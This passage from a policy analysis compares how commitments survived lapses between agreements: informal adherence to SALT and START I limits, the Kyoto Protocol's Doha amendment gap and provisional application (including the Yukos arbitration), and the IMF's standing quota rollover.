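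Putin's original offer covered one year. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia will consider in 2027 whether to continue the voluntary limits that replaced the treaty, so they come up for review around 5 February of that year. No talks on a replacement are under way.

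## SALT and START I: limits kept after expiry without a treaty

Like New START, earlier agreements on US and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 1977 and 2009 before a successor was ready. From 1979 to 1986, the two governments also observed a treaty that neither had ratified. Each time, they adhered to the limits informally, for periods ranging from fourteen months to almost nine years.

| Agreement | Period without legal force | Form of the promise | Verification in that period |
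|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | October 1977 to May 1986 | Two separate declarations, each conditional on the other side's restraint | Satellites, and a joint commission that kept meeting |
| SALT II | June 1979 to November 1986 | Separate statements by the leaders, again conditional | Satellites and the same commission |
| START I | December 2009 to February 2011 | One joint statement, with no numbers or conditions | Satellites and other intelligence, but no inspections |

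### Two declarations in September 1977

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The *Interim Agreement* (1972), as published by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both countries from starting work on more fixed ICBM launchers. It capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each new submarine launcher above 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union had to replace an older launcher. The agreement froze ICBM launchers at unequal levels, since the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union had or was building 1,618, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

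The agreement ran for five years unless a fuller one replaced it sooner, and it had no extension clause. Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* shows that in 1974 the two governments planned for the next agreement to begin in October 1977. In May 1977, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past suggested that they might miss that date and extend the old agreement. Missing it also threatened the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defenses and had no end date. US negotiators had declared in 1972 that failure to agree on fuller limits within five years could justify leaving that treaty.

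The two governments kept the limits in place after the deadline by issuing separate declarations. On 23 September 1977, the United States announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the Interim Agreement or the aims of the continuing talks, provided the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet Union followed with a nearly identical declaration two days later. Neither declaration had an end date or a notice period, whereas the agreement had required six months' notice of withdrawal. Congress had authorized the original agreement, so a formal extension would probably have needed another vote, which the declarations avoided.

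The United States and the Soviet Union had done something similar in 1972. The Interim Agreement entered into force a little over four months after it was signed. Both sides undertook not to do anything it would prohibit during that period, unless one of them gave notice that it would not go ahead with the agreement.

In 1977 a new agreement seemed close. On 27 September, six days before the expiry, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko brought Jimmy Carter a list of concessions. The Office of the Historian's declassified *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that Carter proposed limiting each side to 1,200 multiple-warhead missiles, while Gromyko proposed 1,250. Gromyko thought the work had entered "the home stretch", but the agreement took almost 21 more months.

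Under SALT, each country counted the other's launchers with satellites and other intelligence rather than by inspection, and took its questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum in Geneva. The ABM Treaty had created this commission and also banned interference with satellites, so both the commission and the ban outlasted the Interim Agreement. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the US commissioner, Robert Buchheim, said that the two sides began their August 1979 session by exchanging the notifications required by the Interim Agreement's procedures, almost two years after the agreement had expired.

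By then the commission had a record of settling disputes. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building unfamiliar silos, which would have broken the agreement if they were meant for missiles. After several years of discussion and further intelligence, the United States accepted that they were launch-control posts. In 1976, before the United States could raise the matter, the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. It kept new submarines from sea trials until it had finished the work. The Soviet Union also complained about the shelters that American crews put over missile silos in bad weather. The United States cut their size by almost half in 1977 and, in talks after the agreement had expired, offered to give them up. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, told the same hearing that privacy helped because the two sides could clear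 up an ambiguous sighting before outsiders declared it a violation.

The Soviet Union had more to gain from building. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance testified a month after the expiry that the proposed SALT II limits would force the Soviets to dismantle about 300 missile launchers and bombers. He said the limits would also leave the Soviet force well below the best US estimate of what it would be without an agreement, while US programs "could go forward as planned". Vance wanted the Senate to support the talks, so he had reason to stress Soviet concessions, but his claim fits the two countries' plans. The main American expansion was in weapons that the Interim Agreement did not limit. The Press' *Unscheduled summit talks 'save S.A.L.T.'* (1977) reported that the US Air Force had planned to deploy 200 bombers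 with cruise missiles if there was no new deal.

### SALT II, observed but never ratified

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It gave both countries the same limits:

- 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981
- 1,320 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, taken together
- 1,200 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles alone

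The United States did not ratify SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Carter and Brezhnev each said they would keep to it if the other did. Before the signing, Carter had already promised not to escalate the arms race without a treaty if the Soviet Union showed "comparable and verifiable restraint" (Carter, 1979, *Strategic Arms Limitation White House Statement*).

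Ronald Reagan thought both SALT agreements were flawed but kept the policy. In 1982, just before the strategic arms reduction talks (START) began, he decided that the United States "would not undercut" either agreement as long as the Soviet Union exercised equal restraint, as he later recalled in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986). "Not undercut" is vaguer than "comply with" and close to the duty that article 18 of the Vienna Convention places on a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it.

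Each government had to judge for itself whether the other was showing restraint, as Russia has had to since February 2026. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25, when SALT II allowed only one. Soviet officials called the missile a permitted upgrade of an older one. The administration also complained that the Soviet military encrypted data from missile tests, which made verification harder. Negotiators had argued over encryption in late 1978, according to Time.

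A third complaint was that the Soviet Union exceeded the treaty's overall limit. In 1985, *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put the Soviet force at least 250 over the limit of 2,250. That implies about 2,500 launchers and bombers, roughly what the Soviet Union had declared when it signed the treaty, according to data published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). It had apparently never made the required reduction. Informal adherence had kept the Soviet total roughly frozen but had not led the Soviet Union to scrap 250 weapons for a treaty that was not in force. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders*, Reagan wrote that "no policy of interim restraint is a substitute for an agreement" on deep reductions.

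By 1985 the limits had begun to affect the United States as well, because a new Trident submarine was about to push it over the ceiling on multiple-warhead missiles. In a statement of 10 June, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking several provisions but continued the policy of observing the limits (Reagan Library, 1985). In September the Navy retired an older Poseidon submarine to make room. Reagan had also asked the Pentagon to study responses to Soviet violations, and the Soviet government accused the United States of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

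Speakes (1986) pointed out in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes* that SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if both countries had ratified it. The United States observed it for almost another eleven months. On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that future decisions about US forces would depend on the Soviet threat "and not on standards contained in the SALT structure". The Office of the Historian describes a declassified memorandum with a note from an aide who planned to include SALT I in the announcement along with SALT II unless told otherwise, so the 1977 promise seems to have ended as an afterthought.

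Reagan also retired two more Poseidon submarines, which kept the United States in "technical compliance" for several months (Los Angeles Times, 1986). On 28 November, the Air Force put its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles into service, which took the country over the combined limit of 1,320 for multiple-warhead missiles and cruise-missile bombers.

The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* gives Reagan's main reason as a "continuing pattern of noncompliant Soviet behavior". He also refused to accept a double standard under which only one side complied. Some of the complaints were serious, but the decision also let a bomber program continue past the limit it was about to reach. The end of the promise did not set off an immediate arms race. The Soviet Union announced in December that it would keep to the limits for the time being, and *Memorandum From the President's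 Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)*, addressed to Reagan, still described US policy as one of "utmost restraint".

### START I and the fourteen months after it

START I, signed in 1991, required much deeper cuts than SALT and let each country inspect the other's bases. It expired on 5 December 2009. The two governments could have extended it for five years, but they wanted a new treaty. That April, *Joint Statement by Dmitriy A. Medvedev, President of the Russian Federation* (Medvedev and Obama, 2009) noted that both countries had reached START I's maximum levels "long ago". In July, *The Joint Understanding for The Start Follow On Treaty* (The White House, 2009) directed the two countries' negotiators to finish a successor soon.

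The negotiators missed the deadline. The day before START I expired, the presidents issued the *Joint Statement by the President of the United States of America* (The White House, 2009). They committed themselves, "as a matter of principle", to keep working together "in the spirit of the START Treaty" and expressed their firm intention to bring a new treaty into force as soon as possible. The statement did not mention specific limits or inspections, or make one side's restraint conditional on the other's.

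This vagueness led to some confusion. Robert Gibbs, the White House spokesman, said that "what's in place now will continue", and the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's headline, *START pact to be extended indefinitely as talks continue* (2009), wrongly described the pledge as an extension of the treaty. The Jerusalem Post interpreted the pledge to mean that both sides would respect the limits and keep admitting inspectors. Both sides did respect the limits, but the inspections stopped. American monitors left the missile factory at Votkinsk as the treaty expired, and neither country inspected the other's bases again until April 2011, two months after New START entered into force.

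The loss of inspections mattered less than it might have, because neither government had much reason to build more weapons. Both forces were below START I's limits, and the governments were negotiating lower limits. They signed the new treaty in April 2010 and spent the last ten months of the gap waiting only for ratification.

### Why restraint held

Negotiations helped sustain informal adherence by giving both governments a reason to wait, but adherence could outlast the talks or fail while they were going on. SALT delegations met almost continuously after 1974, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, and when START I expired in 2009, negotiators needed only four more months to finish its successor. In 2025, no talks were under way with less than a year of New START left, according to the Arms Control Association's *Resources on the Preparatory Meeting for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*.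 But the SALT limits had survived without talks from December 1983 to March 1985, after the Soviet Union broke off the START negotiations. And the United States exceeded the SALT II limit only weeks after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed sweeping nuclear cuts at Reykjavik.

Satellite monitoring was probably more important under SALT. Graybeal told the Senate that US planners had turned to limiting launchers in about 1966 because satellites could count them more easily than missiles. A government could therefore check the limits without the other side's help, and the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, still protected its satellites. Satellite monitoring was much less useful in disputes about encrypted test data or the exact type of a new missile, and these disputes did the most damage to the promise in the 1980s.

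Silos and submarines also take years to build, so a government that kept its promise while the other cheated would usually have time to notice and respond. It therefore risked little by waiting. The limit that the United States exceeded in 1986 was easier to break, because the Air Force could equip bombers it already owned with cruise missiles.

Restraint also required both sides to benefit. In 1977 the Soviet Union kept its lead in land-based launchers, and the United States avoided the larger Soviet force its analysts expected without a deal. By 1986 the Reagan administration believed that only the United States was making sacrifices under the arrangement, and it stopped observing the limits soon afterwards.

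### Did either side want more?

The START I limits held mostly because neither side wanted to exceed them. Both countries were already below the limits and wanted to go lower, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a political promise can restrain a government that wants more weapons. The same explanation fits the United States reasonably well in 1977, when it had no pressing need for more launchers.

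A lack of interest in a larger force explains the Soviet Union's behavior less well. In June 1979, twenty months after the Interim Agreement expired, the Soviet Union declared 950 submarine launchers, exactly its old limit. It could have reached that number by chance, but that seems unlikely because it had been dismantling older launchers to make room for new ones. The United States also estimated that the Soviet force would be larger without an agreement, although no one can check what the Soviet Union would have built.

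The submarine that the United States withdrew in 1985 is better evidence, because the government gave up working weapons for a treaty it had not ratified and whose limits had only months left to run. Still, one aging submarine with 16 missiles was a fairly small sacrifice. The two submarines that Reagan retired in 1986 are weaker evidence, since he justified retiring them by the cost of overhauling them. The United States then exceeded the limits rather than hold back the cruise-missile bombers or scrap more missiles to make room for them.

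The promises therefore had some effect, but none survived a large conflict with what a government wanted to build. The three cases may also make informal adherence look stronger than it is, because governments tend to promise restraint when they expect to give up little, and those promises are the easiest to keep.

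## The Kyoto Protocol: new targets applied before they were in force

The limits in SALT, START I and New START expired with the agreements themselves. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in 1997 to limit the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries, has no end date, but each set of its targets covers a fixed period. The first set ran from 2008 to 2012. The second, for 2013 to 2020, entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day it covered. For those eight years, the new targets were agreed but not in force, and each government decided for itself how to apply them.

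Annex B of the Protocol lists each country's target as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. A country's assigned amount, the total it may emit over the period, is its target multiplied by its base-year emissions and the number of years. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and has a target of 80% may emit 640 million tonnes over eight years. Governments can trade parts of their assigned amounts in units of one tonne.

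Developing countries have no targets, and the United States never ratified the Protocol. A developed country also has to consent in writing to its own target, so the other parties can't impose one by majority vote. The cap is the sum of the targets that countries accept.

### A deadline that passed before the deal

New targets take the form of an amendment, which enters into force ninety days after three quarters of the parties have accepted it, and only for those that have. The secretariat of the Protocol's parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), set out the timetable in *Legal considerations relating to a possible gap between the first and subsequent* (July 2010). For new targets to apply from 1 January 2013, 143 of the 190 parties would have to accept them by 3 October 2012. Parliaments would have less than two years to approve the targets if governments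 adopted them at the end of 2010, and less than one if governments waited until the end of 2011.

Governments adopted the targets in Doha on 8 December 2012, two months after the last date for acceptances to take effect in time. A gap was therefore certain before the conference opened.

To allow time for negotiation, the 1997 Protocol required governments to start considering the next targets at least seven years before the first ones expired, and they started in 2005. But it set no deadline for finishing the talks and did not say what would apply if they ran late.

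### The options in 2010

The secretariat's note covered several ways to avoid a gap, including an easier amendment procedure like those in other environmental treaties. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals has an opt-out procedure, under which a change binds every party after a set time, except those that object. The Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants lets each state choose, when it joins, whether changes will bind it automatically or only after it accepts them. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes furthest. Its parties can adjust the limits by consensus or a two-thirds vote, and the adjustments bind all of them without ratification.

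These procedures could not help in 2012, because introducing any of them meant amending the Kyoto Protocol, and three quarters of the parties would have had to accept that amendment. It would also have bound only the parties that accepted it, so for a time some countries would have used the new procedure and others the old one. The UNFCCC secretariat therefore thought easier procedures were more relevant to later periods. It mentioned that governments could adopt a simpler procedure in 2010 and the targets in 2011, but parliaments would still have had to approve the procedure within about two years.

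The proposals were also more cautious than the Montreal rule. One would have put new targets into force after six months for every party that did not object. Another would have allowed adoption by a four-fifths vote. Both would have shortened the ratification gap while still requiring each country's consent to its own target.

Governments could instead apply the new targets provisionally, as article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows. This was the only quick route that created a legal duty, and there were precedents in commodity agreements. The 1994 timber agreement was applied provisionally to cover the gap between two treaties, and the 2001 coffee agreement could enter into force provisionally if too few members ratified it in time. An early draft of the Kyoto amendment, in UNFCCC's *Documentation to facilitate negotiations among Parties* (2010), would have applied the new targets to all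 parties as soon as the old ones ended. That clause was in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on.

Provisional application is voluntary, and the secretariat noted that it can also conflict with national law, since some countries restrict or forbid it. Treaties often make an exception for such laws, but then the other parties cannot be sure what a given country has agreed to apply. Some parties at Doha wanted to arrange provisional application by a simple decision, but there were few cases in which a treaty's governing body had done so.

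The last option was to extend the first period, for example to 2014, with the same targets. This would have been a rollover, though one that governments added later. It also required an amendment, so it would have faced the same delay. Governments could have applied the amendment provisionally, and the secretariat thought old targets might fit existing national laws more easily than new ones. Governments could also have extended the period quickly by a decision at their annual meeting, but the secretariat regarded such a decision as a political commitment with no legal force.

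Every legally binding route therefore depended on either 143 acceptances or each country's willingness to apply the text early. If the 1997 Protocol had included a sentence continuing the old targets until new ones took effect, parliaments would have approved it with the rest of the treaty, and it would have needed no separate ratification. But that sentence might also have led some parliaments to reject the Protocol.

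### What the secretariat expected from a gap

The main effect was that no country would have an international emissions target or an assigned amount after 31 December 2012. This was a lapse rather than a zero default, because emitting without an assigned amount broke no rule.

Much of the rest would survive, as the Protocol and its institutions did not depend on a particular period. Developed countries would still owe financial support to developing ones, for instance. The UNFCCC secretariat was less sure whether each country would still have to maintain a national system for estimating emissions and a registry of its units. These served mainly to show whether a country had met its target, so a country without a target could argue that it no longer needed them. Ordinary emission inventories would continue under the parent convention.

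The future of carbon trading was even less certain. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits that developed countries could count toward their targets. The CDM's two purposes under the Protocol are to help developing countries develop sustainably and to help developed countries meet their targets. If both purposes were essential, the CDM would have to stop registering projects and crediting new reductions once there were no targets, but it could continue if one was enough.

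A separate scheme, joint implementation, covered projects in developed countries. The host government created the credits by converting units from its own assigned amount. The secretariat saw no basis for this during a gap, when the host would have no such units.

A gap between commitment periods also weakened the Protocol's penalty. A country that missed its target in one period was to lose 1.3 tonnes from its next assigned amount for every excess tonne it emitted. Nobody could make that deduction until the next period legally began, so the penalty depended on a further agreement, which is a poor arrangement when targets can lapse.

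### "May" apply

At Doha, many developing countries wanted a legal duty to apply the new targets from 1 January 2013. *Kyoto Protocol second commitment period still mired in differences* (Chee, 2012) reports that some of their delegates argued the targets would in effect be voluntary without one. Australia, speaking for a group that included Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Russia and Ukraine, replied that provisional application was impossible for some of its members and would not make the new period "any more real". The EU took a middle position, promising to apply the new period immediately, regardless of when ratification came.

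UNFCCC's *Outcome of the work of the Ad Hoc Working Group on Further* (2012) includes the three rival texts that negotiators still had two days before the end.

| Text | What parties had to do before the amendment entered into force |
|---|---|
| Draft with an opt-out | Apply it provisionally from 1 January 2013, unless they notified the UN before that date that their constitution, laws or domestic procedures prevented this |
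| Draft with a choice | Choose whether to apply it provisionally; if not, implement their commitments in line with national law |
| Draft with a general duty | Apply their commitments, with no exception and no mention of provisional application |
| Text adopted | Nothing further than the draft with a choice, but with a start date of 1 January 2013 for those that did not apply it provisionally |

The adopted decision, in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting of* (2013), recognizes that parties "may provisionally apply the amendment". Those that do must notify the UN as depositary, the keeper of the treaty's official records. All others "will implement" their commitments consistently with national law. Parties could already have agreed to the first option under general treaty law. The second clause let each country's existing law determine how much it had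 to do, although its wording is firmer. This clause seems closest to the political commitment that the secretariat had described in 2010.

Under the adopted text, a government that did nothing took on no binding target. The draft opt-out would have given such a government a binding target from 1 January unless it publicly declared a legal obstacle within about three weeks.

Negotiators also considered giving countries a reason to apply the amendment early. One draft would have allowed countries to trade emission units only if they had accepted the amendment or were applying it provisionally. Another proposal would have ended certain trading rights on 1 July 2014 for countries that had done neither. Either rule would have left a government worse off if it delayed. The final decision limited trading to countries with new targets but did not require early application. It left one incentive to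 ratify, because a country could count CDM credits toward its new target only once the amendment was in force for it.

The amendment also contained a weak version of the Montreal adjustment. A country could propose to tighten its own target, and the change would pass unless more than three quarters of the parties voting objected. It would then take effect the following January without ratification. Loosening a target still required the full procedure. But the shortcut was part of the amendment, so it had no legal force until the period's last day.

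### Who took part

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* lists the parties and reproduces their declarations, but it includes no notice of provisional application by any country. This may mean that no government used the option that developing countries had fought for, though the database could be missing a notice.

Thirty-seven countries and the EU accepted targets for 2013 to 2020. Japan and Russia had announced in December 2010 that they would not accept one, and New Zealand chose a target outside the Protocol. None of the three had to withdraw, because the old targets lapsed anyway. Canada, whose emissions were far above its first target, did withdraw. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period ended.

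A rollover would have left Japan, Russia and New Zealand with their old targets unless they withdrew from the Protocol. Canada's withdrawal suggests that some might have done so, but leaving a treaty is politically harder than letting a target expire, and all three stayed in.

Ratification was slow. By August 2014, only 11 of the required 144 acceptances had arrived, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2014). Of those 11 countries, only Norway and Monaco had new targets. The EU and many of its members did not ratify until late 2017, when their acceptances helped raise the total to 109 by early 2018, according to IISD.

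The dates in the treaty record suggest a flaw in the rule itself, which made entry into force depend on countries that had no targets to meet. No country with a target has accepted the amendment since Poland did on 28 September 2018, but it took two more years to get enough acceptances from countries without targets. Bolivia, Angola, Ghana, Jamaica and Nigeria deposited theirs between 17 September and 2 October 2020, as the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020) shows. Nigeria's acceptance on 2 October completed the required three quarters, and the United Nations announced the same day that the amendment would enter into force on 31 December, the last day of the period its targets covered.

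The high threshold did not protect any country from an unwanted target, since each country had to consent to its own. If the rule had counted only countries with targets, the amendment could have entered into force at least two years earlier. It might have done so even sooner, because governments had little reason to hurry while more than a hundred other acceptances were missing.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took targets at Doha but never accepted the amendment. One likely reason is a clause that cancelled any part of a country's new eight-year assigned amount above eight times its average annual emissions in 2008 to 2010. Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990 and, after its heavy industry collapsed, 45 a year in 2008 to 2010. A target of 76% of its 1990 emissions would give it 608 units for eight years. The clause would cancel 248 of them, leaving enough to emit 45 a year. Ukraine,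 whose target was 76%, attached a note to the amendment rejecting any cancellation of what it called "legitimately acquired sovereign property".

### Emissions stayed down, mostly for other reasons

The EU used its own law to keep its promise to apply the new targets at once. When it accepted the amendment in December 2017, it declared that the binding rules to implement its target were "already in force". These included the EU's emissions trading system and national limits for sectors outside it. Governments could enforce these rules in EU courts whatever the status of the Protocol. Italy stated in 2016 that its obligations under the amendment would begin only when the EU and all its members had accepted it, but EU law still required Italy to cut its emissions.

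The EU's target was an average of 20% below base-year emissions over the eight years. In 2012 its emissions were already almost a fifth below the 1990 level. They were about a quarter below it in 2019 and nearly a third below it in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. The EU met its target comfortably, but it had started close to the required level, so the target was a weak test of restraint, like the START I limits in 2009.

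Norway is a better test. Its target was 16% below the 1990 level, and its domestic emissions were still close to the 1990 level. It accepted the amendment early, in June 2014, and bought foreign credits to cover the difference. This is evidence of restraint before the target was in force, but only modest evidence, because credits had become very cheap.

### Why credits collapsed

The price of a CDM credit, which stands for one tonne of avoided emissions, fell from more than €10 in early 2011 to less than €1 by the end of 2012. It fell before the gap began, so the gap itself did not cause the fall, though the secretariat had warned that a gap could freeze carbon trading.

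Investors might have been anticipating it, but weak demand explains more. European companies were the main buyers, and they needed fewer credits after the recession cut their emissions. From 2013, EU law also stopped them from using credits from newly registered projects outside the world's poorest countries. Ratifying the amendment earlier would have changed neither fact. The CDM had also issued more than a billion credits by the autumn of 2012, and Japan, Canada, Russia and New Zealand had no new Kyoto targets to meet by buying more.

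Surplus allowances from the first period added to the glut. Russia, Ukraine and other countries whose industry had shrunk in the 1990s held large amounts that they had never needed. At Doha, governments let countries with new targets keep their surplus but restricted its use. A country could use its surplus only if its emissions exceeded its new assigned amount, and it could buy other countries' surplus only up to 2% of its own first-period assigned amount. Australia, the EU, Japan, Norway and Switzerland were among those that declared they would not buy or use other countries' surplus, so a seller with valid allowances could have almost no buyers.

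The legal gap had a clearer effect on joint implementation. The committee that supervised it reported in 2015 that activity had virtually ceased, because countries could not create credits until they had ratified the amendment and issued their new units (IISD (2015)). The secretariat had foreseen this problem five years earlier. The CDM faced the same weak demand but did not draw on any country's assigned amount, and it kept registering projects and issuing credits. The comparison suggests that weak demand alone would have shrunk joint implementation without stopping it.

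Even so, the gap probably prevented little trade. Russia and Ukraine had supplied most of the credits from joint implementation. Russia had no new target and so could not have taken part, and Ukraine would have lost its surplus under the cancellation clause.

### Yukos and the limits of a domestic-law exception

The draft opt-out at Doha excused any party whose "constitution, laws or regulations" were inconsistent with provisional application. That wording comes from article 45(1) of the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects foreign investors in the energy sector. The secretariat had quoted the article as a model in 2010, when one of the largest legal disputes in history already centered on it.

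Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. Under article 45(1), each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally "to the extent that" this was not inconsistent with its domestic law. Between 2003 and 2007, the Russian authorities imposed large tax claims on the oil company Yukos, auctioned its main production unit and drove it into bankruptcy. Three companies that had owned most of Yukos's shares brought claims under the treaty before arbitrators in The Hague.

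The arbitrators could hear the case only if Russia had been bound by the treaty's arbitration clause. Russia argued that its law did not allow arbitration of such disputes and that a government's signature could not commit the country without parliament's approval. The outcome depended on what the exception meant, and the arbitrators and the Dutch courts interpreted it differently.

| Decision | Reading of the exception | Result |
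|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators, 2009 | A signatory escapes only if its law forbids provisional application as such; otherwise the whole treaty applies | Russia was bound, and in 2014 the arbitrators awarded the shareholders more than $50 billion |
| The Hague District Court, 2016 | Every treaty provision that conflicts with national law drops out, including arbitration if national law gives no basis for it | The court annulled the awards |
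| The Hague Court of Appeal, 2020 | A provision drops out only if national law rules out applying that kind of provision provisionally | The court restored the awards |

In November 2021, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the Court of Appeal's reading. It sent Russia's separate claim that the shareholders had obtained the awards by fraud to a court in Amsterdam, which rejected it in 2024. On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal, ending almost eleven years of litigation over the awards in the Dutch courts. With interest, Russia now owes more than $65 billion. It has not paid, and the shareholders are trying to seize Russian state assets in other countries.

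A state can also remain bound after it decides to end provisional application. Russia gave notice in August 2009 that it would not become a party to the Energy Charter Treaty, but investments made before the notice took effect remain protected under the treaty for twenty years after that date.

The District Court's reading is nevertheless easy to defend. The words "to the extent that" suggest that a treaty can apply in part, and the International Law Commission stresses that provisional application is not a way to bypass domestic procedures. But if a state could rely on any conflict with its own law to avoid applying a provision, its partners would have to study its entire legal system to learn what it had promised, and it could change its promise by changing its law. The arbitrators avoided that problem, but they had to read "to the extent that" almost as "if" to do so.

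The Yukos duty was so costly partly because the shareholders had lost billions of dollars and could bring a claim themselves. No company or citizen had a comparable right to damages when a country exceeded its Kyoto target, and the Protocol's own penalty could not apply until the amendment entered into force. Provisionally applied Doha targets would have been legally binding, but probably much easier to ignore than the Yukos duty.

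It is safer for drafters to require governments to declare any domestic obstacle before provisional application begins, as the rejected Doha text would have done. The members of the Energy Charter Treaty allowed for such declarations when they adopted amendments to it in December 2024. Liechtenstein declared in February 2025 that it could not accept provisional application (Energy Charter Secretariat, *Declaration by the Principality of Liechtenstein under Paragraph 3(a) of the Energy*, 2025). Its partners learned this within three months, whereas Russia's partners had no final answer until 2021 on whether Russia had been bound.

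## IMF quotas: old shares that stay until new ones are approved

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Each of its 191 members has a quota with no expiry date. If the members agree on new quotas, the old ones stay in force until the new ones take effect. This permanent rollover prevents a gap like the one that opened under the Kyoto Protocol in 2013, and it has kept the IMF running through two long delays in ratification. In both, the United States alone was enough to hold up a change that most other members had accepted.

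### What a quota fixes

A quota is the sum a member country contributes to the IMF. The IMF states it in special drawing rights (SDRs), its unit of account, which are worth about $1.35 each. The member pays up to a quarter of its quota in SDRs or a major currency and the rest in its own currency. The quota helps determine how much the member may borrow, and it gives the member most of its votes.

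Each member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes. Of these votes, 3,007 come from its quota and 1,452 are basic votes. The United States has a quota of SDR 82,994.2 million, according to the IMF. This gives it about 831,000 votes, or 16.49% of the total.

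The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, requires 85% of all votes for any change in quotas, so the United States can block a change alone. The Articles also require a general review of quotas at least every five years, and they prevent a member's quota from changing until that member has consented and paid. Because this rule keeps existing quotas in place, the drafters did not need a separate clause for deadlock. The fifteenth review ended in February 2020 without an increase, and every quota stayed as it was.

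### The reform that waited for Congress

On 15 December 2010, the IMF's governors approved a package to double total quotas and move more than six percentage points of the total to fast-growing emerging economies. All directors on the executive board, which runs the IMF day to day, would also be elected, whereas the five largest member countries had previously appointed their own. The governors hoped to complete the changes by October 2012.

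The new quotas needed the consent of members holding 70% of total quotas, and members gave it long before the reform took effect. But the governors had tied the quotas to the change in board elections, which amended the Articles and so had to be accepted by three fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. The United States had almost 17% of the votes, so no member's quota could change until Congress acted.

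Barack Obama's administration asked Congress for approval in 2013. Congress left the reform out of a spending bill in January 2014. That March, it also left the reform out of an aid package for Ukraine, after House Republicans had asked for the delay of an unrelated tax rule in return. On 17 December 2015, the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015) proposed giving members another six months to consent. The next day, Obama signed a spending law in which Congress approved the reform. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016, just over five years after the governors' vote and more than three years after their target date.

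| Member | Share of quotas until January 2016 | Share after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| India | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Brazil | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Russia | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Germany | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| United States | 17.7% | 17.4% |

China lost the most from the delay. Until 2016 its quota was smaller than France's or the United Kingdom's, although by 2014 its economy was more than three times the size of either. The practical loss is harder to judge, because the executive board usually decides by consensus, and an extra 2.4% of quotas might have changed few decisions.

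The reform would have cut the United States' share by only 0.3 percentage points and left its veto intact, so the country is very unlikely to have delayed the reform to protect its share. Germany gained more from the delay but had accepted the reform. Under rollover, an incumbent can keep the old shares in place for years without particularly wanting them, as long as its legislature has other priorities.

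### What the waiting countries did

At first, the countries that expected larger shares offered the IMF more money. In June 2012, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (the BRICS) pledged to lend it $75 billion and said they expected the 2010 reform to follow in good time. In April 2014, with the reform still blocked, the G20 group of large economies gave the United States until the end of the year to approve it and asked the IMF for ways to proceed if Congress missed that date. One idea was to separate the new quotas from the amendment, but this required another 85% vote, which the United States could have blocked.

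The BRICS then built their own institutions. In July 2014 they founded the New Development Bank, in which the five founders took equal shares, and set up a $100 billion reserve arrangement from which members could borrow in a crisis. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016, the same month the IMF reform took effect. China has more than a quarter of the votes there, and the bank's most important decisions need three quarters, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

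The delay was only one motive for this. Both banks mainly finance infrastructure, which the IMF does not finance, and China would probably have wanted its own bank even without the delay. The reserve arrangement was the closest substitute for the IMF, but under its original terms a country could draw only 30% of its allowance without an IMF programme. The BRICS were now better off than before if the quota talks failed, but they still could not manage without the IMF.

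### The 50% increase agreed in 2023

In December 2023, the governors ended the sixteenth review by approving a 50% increase in every member's quota. The increase would raise total quotas from roughly SDR 476 billion to SDR 716 billion. Yaregal points out that voting shares would hardly change, because all quotas rise by the same percentage.

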